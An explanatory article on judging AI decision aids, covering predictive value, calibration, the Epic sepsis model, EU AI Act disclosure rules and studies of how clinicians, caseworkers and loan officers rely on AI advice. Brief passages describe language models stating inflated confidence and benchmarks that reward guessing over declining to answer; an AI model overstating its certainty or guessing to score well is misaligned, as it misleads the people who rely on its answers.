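### Why "95% accurate" can mean mostly false alarms

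The alarm sounds for 90% of patients who have sepsis, which is its sensitivity. It stays silent for 95% of patients who do not, which is its specificity. How far a nurse should trust an alarm also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. Two hospitals with 10,000 patients each would get these results:

| | 2% have sepsis | 20% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 2,000 |
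| Correct alarms | 180 | 1,800 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 200 |
| False alarms | 490 | 400 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 27% | 82% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.9% | 94.0% |

In general, the share of alarms that are correct, or positive predictive value, is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

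Overall accuracy is nearly the same at both hospitals, yet an alarm is probably false at the first and probably true at the second. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare conditions. At the first hospital, an alarm that never sounded would be correct for 98% of patients, making it more accurate than the working one.

An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. If a nurse can rule out sepsis in a few minutes, 490 unnecessary checks may be acceptable for the sake of catching 180 of 200 cases. But the nurse needs to know that about three in four alarms are false, and that about 99.8% of patients who don't trigger the alarm are free of sepsis. The same arithmetic applies to fraud flags on benefit claims. If fraud is rare, a caseworker who takes every flag as proof would accuse mostly honest people.

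The provider cannot calculate the share of correct alarms for a hospital whose patients it has no data on. Each operator has to calculate that share from its own prevalence, and preferably from its own results, because sensitivity and specificity can also vary between sites.

### Subgroups and probabilities

The alarm's overall sensitivity of 90% doesn't show how often it misses sepsis in cancer patients. If a tenth of the people with sepsis also have cancer, the alarm could catch only 72% of cases in cancer patients and 92% in everyone else, and still average 90% overall. A nurse on a cancer ward needs to know the sensitivity for cancer patients.

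Figures for small groups should come with the number of cases. A system that caught 20 of 25 cases has an observed sensitivity of 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 59% and 93%.

Calibration matters when the system gives a probability instead of a simple alarm. A model is calibrated if, for every probability $p$ it gives,

$$P(\text{sepsis} \mid \text{stated risk} = p) = p$$

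A model that reported double each patient's real risk would still rank patients in the right order, so a nurse could use it to decide whom to see first. But it would mislead a doctor deciding whether a 40% risk justifies strong antibiotics, because the real risk would be 20%. Calibration alone is not enough either. At the hospital with 2% prevalence, a model that gave every patient a risk of 2% would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would not show which patients are at higher risk.

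A model calibrated at one hospital can be badly wrong at another. Suppose sepsis looks the same at both hospitals and differs only in prevalence, affecting 2% of patients at the first and 20% at the second. The odds that a patient has sepsis, before any examination, are then about 12 times as high at the second hospital. A patient whose signs indicate a 10% risk at the first would have a risk of about 58% at the second.

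Users also need to know exactly what the system predicts. Predicted health costs, for example, are a poor measure of health needs. The California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2019 study of a widely used tool that treated costs as a measure of needs and underestimated the needs of Black patients.

### Epic's sepsis model: claimed and observed

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, had a sepsis model with the same purpose as the invented alarm. In June 2021, a team at the University of Michigan's hospital system published a test of it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic's fact sheet gave 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely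 used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

The figures for alerts were more useful to a nurse. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of the stays. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, so it missed two-thirds of the cases, and only about 12% of its alerts were correct.

Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to matter to hospitals or patients. The Michigan team also excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened, because an alert that arrives once the patient is on antibiotics may be correct but doesn't help. When providers make a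 performance claim, they should therefore state how they defined the outcome and how early the system has to predict it.

These results are for an earlier version of Epic's model. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and begun recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. The old figures are weak evidence of how well the new version performs at a given hospital.

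Later research supports testing at each site. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The table above, however, assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals. If they are lower where sepsis is more common, fewer than 82% of alarms at the second hospital would be correct.

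Researchers at Northwell Health systematically reviewed Epic's prediction tools for conditions other than sepsis. According to TechTarget, the review combined 22 outside evaluations covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, and no model's average AUROC exceeded 0.79. That can be good enough for some purposes, but a hospital can't tell from an average across sites how well a model will perform on its own patients.

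### What the AI Act requires in instructions for use

Article 13 of the AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for much of this information. The instructions for use must be concise, complete, correct and clear. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, they must include at least:

- the provider's identity and the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy the provider measured and the operator can expect, the metrics it used, and known circumstances that could change the result
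- circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where applicable, what the system can provide to help explain its output, and how to interpret that output
- when appropriate, performance for particular groups, and details of the input data or of the data used for training and testing
- changes the provider planned in advance, and measures for human oversight
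- the computing resources and maintenance the system needs, including software updates, its expected lifetime and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs

A provider could meet many of these requirements and still leave a nurse unable to interpret an alarm. The article does not name positive predictive value or calibration, lets the provider choose the metrics, and requires performance figures for groups only "when appropriate". An operator could argue that it cannot interpret an output without knowing how often that output is right, but it is safer to ask for sensitivity, specificity and calibration in the contract.

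Providers write the instructions for the bank or hospital, so a loan officer may never see them. Someone at the bank has to turn them into guidance its staff can use. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guide that goes through the requirements one by one.

None of this is compulsory yet. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

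### Model cards and medical labels

Article 13 resembles the model card, a short standard document that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Developers use it to describe a model's intended use, training and test data, performance and limitations. Mitchell and colleagues emphasized reporting results separately for different groups and for combinations of characteristics, such as older women. Publishing a card is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and nobody necessarily checks the card's contents.

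The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices that contain AI, published transparency principles with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024. The regulators advise manufacturers to tell doctors, patients and others about a device's purpose, performance, limitations and, where available, its logic, and to do so when people need the information, such as when an update changes the device. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices included a sample model card. Such guidance is not binding, though device makers have separate legal duties about labelling.

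Much hospital software never goes through FDA review. US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024) created a certification requirement for "decision support interventions" in certified record systems. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply in these systems.

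| | Model card | FDA principles | US health-software rule | AI Act, Article 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Condition of certification | Binding |
| Systems covered | Any model | Medical devices with machine learning | Predictive tools that developers supply with certified health records | High-risk systems |
| Main readers | Anyone considering the model | Doctors, patients, hospital managers | Staff of hospitals and practices | Operators |
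| Results for groups | Central to the proposal | Advised where relevant | Fairness measures required | "When appropriate" |
| Updates | Version and date | Tell people about changes | Developers must keep the information current | Planned changes and maintenance |

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the 31 facts covered who built and paid for a tool, its purpose and known risks, the data behind it, and its testing and upkeep. Developers also had to manage each tool's risks. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the combined requirements as the closest the United States had come to a model-card mandate for clinical AI.

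### The United States removes its AI label

That mandate is about to end. In December 2025 the Office proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final version, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removed only 14, but it dropped both the AI disclosures and the risk-management requirement. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the publication date as 28 October 2026 and the main effective date as 28 December, when developers will no longer have to supply the 31 facts.

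In its proposal, the Office, then called ASTP/ONC (2025), argued that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the information. It said it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at the information, or that the disclosures had improved care. It also cited a presidential order to remove obstacles to American AI.

The lack of evidence is a weak argument for removal, since the information had been available for less than a year and hospitals rarely publish records of which screens their staff open. The point about clinicians is much stronger, because few nurses will read about training data during a night shift, but clinicians were not the only intended readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters said the label was really meant for hospitals' purchasing, safety and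 governance teams.

California's inquiry suggests that those teams need help. Many hospitals told the California Department of Justice that they relied on vendors' assurances that tools were ethical and unbiased, and generally had little insight into how the models worked. The department also cites a Coalition for Health AI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The respondents were members of a group that promotes responsible AI, so they probably care more about transparency than most, and their ratings don't show that they would use the information.

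*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government expects the rule to save $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the AI label cost.

Hospitals can still demand the same facts by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for them again with every model update and keeping a local record of how often staff override a tool. Large hospital systems can probably insist on such contracts. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer people to read the answers, so it loses the most from the change.

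Users can learn a lot from a record of how often reviewers override a system. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI that screens requests for treatment in six states. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the total to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. This does not prove that the AI made 22 mistakes, because a system can be designed to leave unclear cases to people. But reviewers should treat a request that the AI has not approved as undecided, and should not count the missing approval against the patient.

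### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A sepsis model has one purpose, so its provider can at least measure performance on that task. The provider of a general-purpose language model cannot test every use customers may find for it, and instead publishes the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions.

When a benefits agency uses a language model to extract savings figures from bank statements, the model's high score on law or medicine exams is some evidence of general ability. But the score doesn't show how the model handles a blurred scan, a joint account or a statement in another language. The benchmark's questions may also have been in the model's training data, and the agency's instructions and software can change the result.

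Errors also add up over a long task. If a model reads each item on a form correctly 98% of the time and errors are independent, it reads all the items on a 20-item form correctly only about 67% of the time ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). An agency that tells caseworkers the model is "98% accurate" should say whether that figure is for items or whole forms.

The agency has to run its own test on past files for which staff have carefully established the right answer. The test should use the same model version, instructions and document scanner as daily work, and count invented figures separately from missed ones. Even after 300 files without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%.

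The AI Act may make this a legal requirement. Once the high-risk rules apply, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, such as deciding who gets benefits, generally counts as the provider. It would then have to provide the instructions for use itself and could not simply give staff the original developer's benchmark table.

### Can a language model say how sure it is?

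An operator could ask the model for its confidence and have staff check the doubtful answers. This works only if the stated confidence is calibrated. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $a_b$ is the share of the group's answers that are correct and $c_b$ is their average stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with a stated confidence of 95%, of which 80% are correct, and 400 with a stated confidence of 60%, of which 55% are correct. The error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points. Nine of those points come from the high-confidence answers, which staff would be least likely to check.

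Much of the published evidence concerns models that providers have since replaced. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The average gap was below 1 percentage point before the model was trained to be an assistant and about 7 points afterwards. Asking models to state their confidence worked worse. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) found that models were usually overconfident and mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%.

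Current models are right far more often than earlier ones, but higher accuracy alone does not make their confidence reliable. A model that reports 99% confidence and is right 95% of the time makes five times as many errors as its confidence implies. A model that is well calibrated on a benchmark may not be well calibrated on bank statements. Deployers can check this by recording the model's confidence during the local test, comparing it with the results, and repeating the comparison after every update.

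### When should the system decline to answer?

A system should hand a case to a person when the task falls outside its intended purpose, when an essential document is missing or when documents conflict. It should also decline when it is too unsure. Let $p$ be the probability that its answer is right, $C$ the cost of a wrong answer and $R$ the cost of having a person do the work. If the person would get it right, the system should answer only when the expected cost of its errors is below $R$:

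$$(1 - p)\,C < R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{R}{C}$$

If a caseworker's check costs €8 and a wrong benefit refusal does €400 of harm, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 98%. Overconfidence undermines this rule. If the system's stated confidence is 99% but it is right only 90% of the time, each answer saves an €8 check but causes an average of €40 in harm.

Ordinary benchmarks can reward the wrong behaviour here. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that tests which give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models of the time on a test of short factual questions:

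| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. Users should therefore see all three figures for their own task.

Disagreement between repeated runs is another warning sign. If a model extracts €12,000 from a statement in three runs and €9,000 in two, a caseworker should read the statement. Agreement is less informative, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

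Declining to answer also has a downside for decision-subjects. If a system declines to answer on 5% of ordinary applications but 40% of those from seasonal workers, the seasonal workers will wait longer. The operator should track these rates and make sure staff do not treat "no answer" as evidence against the applicant.

### A notice for loan officers

The hypothetical lender could put most of this on one page. All the figures below are made up. Even if such a page were accurate, that would not show how officers would react to it.

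> Use version 7 of the credit score to help decide on personal loans of up to €20,000 for adults. Do not use it for business loans or to set an interest rate. Errors in the file can make the score wrong, so income and debt figures must be less than three months old. The credit bureau has sometimes recorded one person's missed payment under another person's name, so ask the applicant about any missed payment before you refuse. Of the last 5,500 applicants we approved and followed for a year, 215 (3.9%) defaulted. We do not know how many of the 4,500 we refused would have repaid. The system predicted that 4% of applicants scoring 350 to 399 would default, and 5% did; for scores of 400 or more, it predicted 2%, and 2% did. A score just below the cutoff of 350 is weak evidence against an applicant. In a trial we lent to 200 people who scored 340 to 349, and 94% repaid, the same as just above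 the cutoff. Read the whole file before you decide on anyone scoring 340 to 359. We have approved only 60 seasonal workers, too few to tell how well the score works for them, so check their income over a full year. If a figure is missing or two records conflict, you will see "no score". This does not count against the applicant. Decide from the documents or ask the credit team. You may decide against the score in either direction, but write down why. If a score looks wrong, tell the credit team the same day, because other files may have the same fault.

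Updates need their own message, before they take effect. Officers learn from experience what a score of 320 looks like, and a change to the formula can make that experience misleading overnight. An operator that rents its model can give advance warning only if the provider warns it first, so the contract should require notice or let the operator stay on a fixed version while it tests the new one. The lender's message might read:

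> From 1 June, version 8 will take off 60 points for each missed payment instead of 40. For example, an applicant with an income of €3,000, one missed payment and debt at 30% of income will score 300 instead of 320. When we ran both versions on last month's applications, version 7 refused 45% and version 8 refused 48%. Until the end of August, the credit team will review every application that version 8 refuses but version 7 would have approved. Applications received by 31 May stay on version 7. The default rates in your notice are for version 7 and should not be quoted for version 8 scores. We will not have a full year of results for version 8 until loans made in June have run for twelve months.

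## Do users rely on a system more sensibly when they are told more?

The lender's notice tells loan officers where the score tends to go wrong, but it helps applicants only if officers follow the system's good recommendations and reject its bad ones. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure it, describes it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

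Total accuracy can hide both. Suppose the invented lender's system recommends approving or refusing each of 100 applications, and 80 of its recommendations are correct. Three officers each make 80 correct decisions:

| Officer | Correct recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Ben | 60 | 20 | 80 |
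| Carla | 68 | 12 | 80 |

Anna never catches an error. Ben catches them all but rejects 20 good recommendations, and Carla makes both kinds of mistake. Suppose a new explanation leads Carla to accept 76 of the 80 correct recommendations but reject only 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to 84%, although she catches fewer errors than before. Comparing how often she accepts correct advice with how often she accepts wrong advice is more informative than accuracy. That gap shrinks from 45 percentage points (85% − 40%) to 35 (95% − 60%), so the explanation has made her more willing to accept advice but no better at telling correct advice from wrong.

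Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found something similar when 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photos alone and from the specifications alone. When those two conclusions agreed, seeing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants' overall accuracy still rose by 3.8 points. The agreement should not have reassured them, because the system was right just as often when the two conclusions differed. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong advice.

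### Explanations and the system's mistakes

Many researchers hoped that a strange explanation would alert people to a wrong answer. In early studies, people were more accurate with explanations than on their own, which seemed encouraging. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI alone was more accurate than the people in those studies, so anything that made them agree with it more would have raised their accuracy.

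Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as its users. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time. Accuracy was 88% when the words behind the AI's answer were highlighted, which was not significantly different. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong.

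People may not rely on a model more sensibly even when they can read its formula. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula that produced them. People who saw a formula with two inputs were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw a model with eight inputs and a hidden formula.

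The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see this amount corrected the price less than people who could not.

Experts do not necessarily do better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 with image explanations showing what the model had relied on. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. Explanations may have helped a little with the biased model, but the difference was not significant, and its confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

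Some of these explanations clearly showed that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who saw the highlighted bones still had to realise they were irrelevant to pneumonia and then reach the right diagnosis without the model.

### When the system is usually right

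Over-reliance gets most of the attention, but under-reliance becomes more costly as systems improve. Let $a$ be the share of recommendations that are correct, $r$ the share of correct ones that an officer accepts and $s$ the share of wrong ones that the officer rejects. If there are only two possible decisions, the officer's accuracy is

$$a\,r + (1-a)\,s$$

The officer improves on the system only by rejecting more wrong recommendations than correct ones. Suppose an officer accepts 90% of correct recommendations and rejects 60% of wrong ones. With a system that is right 80% of the time, 84% of the officer's decisions will be correct. With a system that is right 98% of the time, the same behaviour gives 89.4%, much worse than following every recommendation. About nine in ten of the officer's rejections would be mistakes.

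This arithmetic helps explain the results of *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Working together brought gains where people alone were better than the AI, and losses where the AI alone was better.

The update for generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Gains over people alone were larger in studies with explanations. The explanations may have improved people's judgement, or they may have made people agree more often with a system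 that was better than they were, which would also raise accuracy. The comparison was exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

In one experiment, professionals both followed wrong advice and failed to follow correct advice. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits difficult questions about food benefits. Caseworkers without help got 49% right, and those who saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot that was 96–100% accurate did 27 percentage points better. But on the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, misleading people who would often have known the answer. On the hardest questions, caseworkers got 22% right without a chatbot and only 65% right with one that was always correct, though they had no way of knowing that it was.

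Doctors also seem to have relied on AI too little in a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

### Do step-by-step reasons help professionals?

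The best recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In this experiment 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. Some worked alone, and the others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
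|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked, with short reasons | 65% for the top choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot errors. The last column supports this only when that format is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as they did with almost no reasoning.

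The model was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, which probably explains part of the gain. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that allowed for this difference. The advantage was not significant among cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, but limiting the comparison to these cases may have excluded some where the reasoning mattered most.

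Other medical studies are less encouraging. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, found that biased answers removed much of the benefit of AI for doctors and that adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it, but the second increase was not significant.

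### Why people miss the errors

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. An explanation can help if it makes checking easier. A loan officer who reads "One missed payment, reported by a phone company on 3 March" knows which record to check and whom to ask, while "The applicant's profile indicates elevated risk" gives the officer nothing to look up. Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations similarly failed because they described how the system had reached its answer but added no evidence about the car.

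Explanations can also distract people from the case they are judging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people who saw the formula had so much to take in that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. When the screen flagged an apartment as unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

Fluent reasons may persuade people whether or not they are true. Some German trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said plausible-sounding answers could be a source of bias. This seems likely, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested it directly. The radiologists' results suggest that fluency is not the whole explanation, because they followed wrong diagnoses no more often with long chains of reasoning than with brief answers. They followed wrong diagnoses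 more often with ranked lists, perhaps because five named diseases looked like a complete set of possibilities.

### Confidence, warnings and a first opinion

Designers can give users better information about a system's reliability or get them to weigh the evidence themselves, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking.

A confidence score helps users decide which answers to check. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, showing confidence alone helped as much as showing confidence and explanations together, and some participants set their own threshold, such as trusting the AI only when its confidence was above 85%. But even calibrated confidence doesn't protect users from errors the system makes with high confidence, such as a credit score based on someone else's missed payment.

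Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of measures with 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the doctors had training in AI and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on ratings from three models from different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

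This result is promising, because the information varied with the case and the doctors were using a fairly recent model. But we can't tell from the trial how much of the effect came from the traffic light and how much from the accuracy statement. A general statement such as "92% accurate" is probably less useful, since it gives a doctor the same reason to trust every answer. The traffic light could mislead doctors if all three models made the same mistake, because people tend to treat agreement as confirmation.

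Warnings about known failures seem to work best when they appear with the case they concern, as the message about unusual apartments did. The invented lender could show "check whose payment this is" beside every missed payment that the credit bureau matched by surname and date of birth. Officers would probably stop reading the warning if it appeared on every file.

General training is not enough. The 44 doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Planted errors in three of six ChatGPT-4o recommendations still lowered scores by 14.0 points. The trial had no untrained group, so doctors without the training might have done even worse.

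Training users on a particular system's errors may be more useful. Mishra and colleagues report that information about where a system tends to be accurate has helped people tell good advice from bad in earlier experiments. Some of Bansal and colleagues' participants relied on the AI less after seeing it fail on book reviews, and one began reading every review carefully. A lender could have officers practise on old files, including some with misfiled payments, and show them the right answer after each one. It would still have to test whether officers then caught more errors in their daily work.

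Asking users for their own judgement first can keep them from starting with the system's answer. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate every price before seeing the model, those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. Other differences between the experiments could have contributed. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which forcing people to think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance but took more effort.

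Asking people to form their own view before they see the system's suggestion can also make the suggestion less helpful, which is a drawback when the system is usually right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors much more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards. A lender might therefore ask for a loan officer's own view first only on borderline applications, where the score is least informative.

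### From written cases to busy offices

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a laboratory experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

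These figures do not measure how often such mistakes happen in hospitals. The AI was simulated, and its first ten suggestions were always right so that it would seem credible. After that, 12 of 40 were wrong. A real system might fail much less often, which would reduce the harm but also give radiologists less practice at noticing its failures. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis use written cases or structured tasks, whereas doctors in a consultation are still gathering information.

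Time pressure probably makes over-reliance worse. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites a finding that people rely on algorithms when they have to decide quickly. Workplaces can offer protections that experiments lack, such as colleagues to consult and evidence the system didn't have.

The largest field experiment here found little over-reliance. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models scored each of 19,545 applications to a selective American college. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially. This is reassuring, because it means an arbitrary choice of model did not decide who got in. But the result would have been the same if admissions officers had ignored the scores, so the experiment does not show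 that they used them well.

Grimon and Mills (2025) offer stronger evidence in *Better Together?* because they measured what happened to people afterwards. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 cases, they could consult a risk score from 1 to 20. Access to the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injuries by 21% without increasing the number of investigations. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score, which drew on the family's past records, left them more time to discuss the new allegation and what had changed at home.

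Grimon and Mills think the group discussion and the extra information probably mattered, but the experiment did not test either separately. The result fits the earlier finding from Allegheny County, where staff with access to the caller's account were less likely to follow faulty scores. A loan officer who works alone and sees only the score has neither advantage.

People may also stop using a tool. Use of the caseworkers' chatbot tended to decline in a 14-week workplace pilot in Los Angeles, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. Nava Labs, which developed the chatbot, reports that some caseworkers forgot about it because they rarely needed it, while others feared that its rules were out of date and wanted a "last updated" date on every answer. That date would be easy to add and would give caseworkers information they could act on.

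### What to measure after release

Operators cannot reliably tell whether explanations help by asking users. The radiologists rated all three formats as similarly helpful, although accuracy differed between formats. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate with AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so their ratings showed that it had changed their minds but not whether it had improved their answers.

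The lender needs the four counts behind the table of officers: how many correct recommendations officers accepted, how many correct ones they rejected, and the same two counts for wrong recommendations. It cannot get these from ordinary records, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. It can mix old files with known right answers into the officers' work, as in the test for reviewers of complaints. Officers should know that test files exist but not which ones they are, and no real applicant's loan should depend on the result.

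To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75%, the lender would also need about 150 wrong recommendations with each screen, old and new. It would need more if a few officers handled most of them, since decisions by the same officer tend to be similar.

The lender should choose at random which officers get a new explanation or warning, so it can compare them with colleagues who don't. It should also record how long officers spend on each file and whether they open the record behind a missed payment. If an explanation halves the time per file but officers stop opening those records, the faster reviews may be harming applicants.

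The lender should break down results by officers' workload and experience, because an average can obscure the results of a team that has no time to check anything. It should also compare results across groups of applicants. If officers override mistaken refusals for salaried workers but not for seasonal ones, their judgement is adding an unfairness that tests of the model alone would miss. The lender should repeat these tests after each update and again some months later, when officers have grown used to the system.
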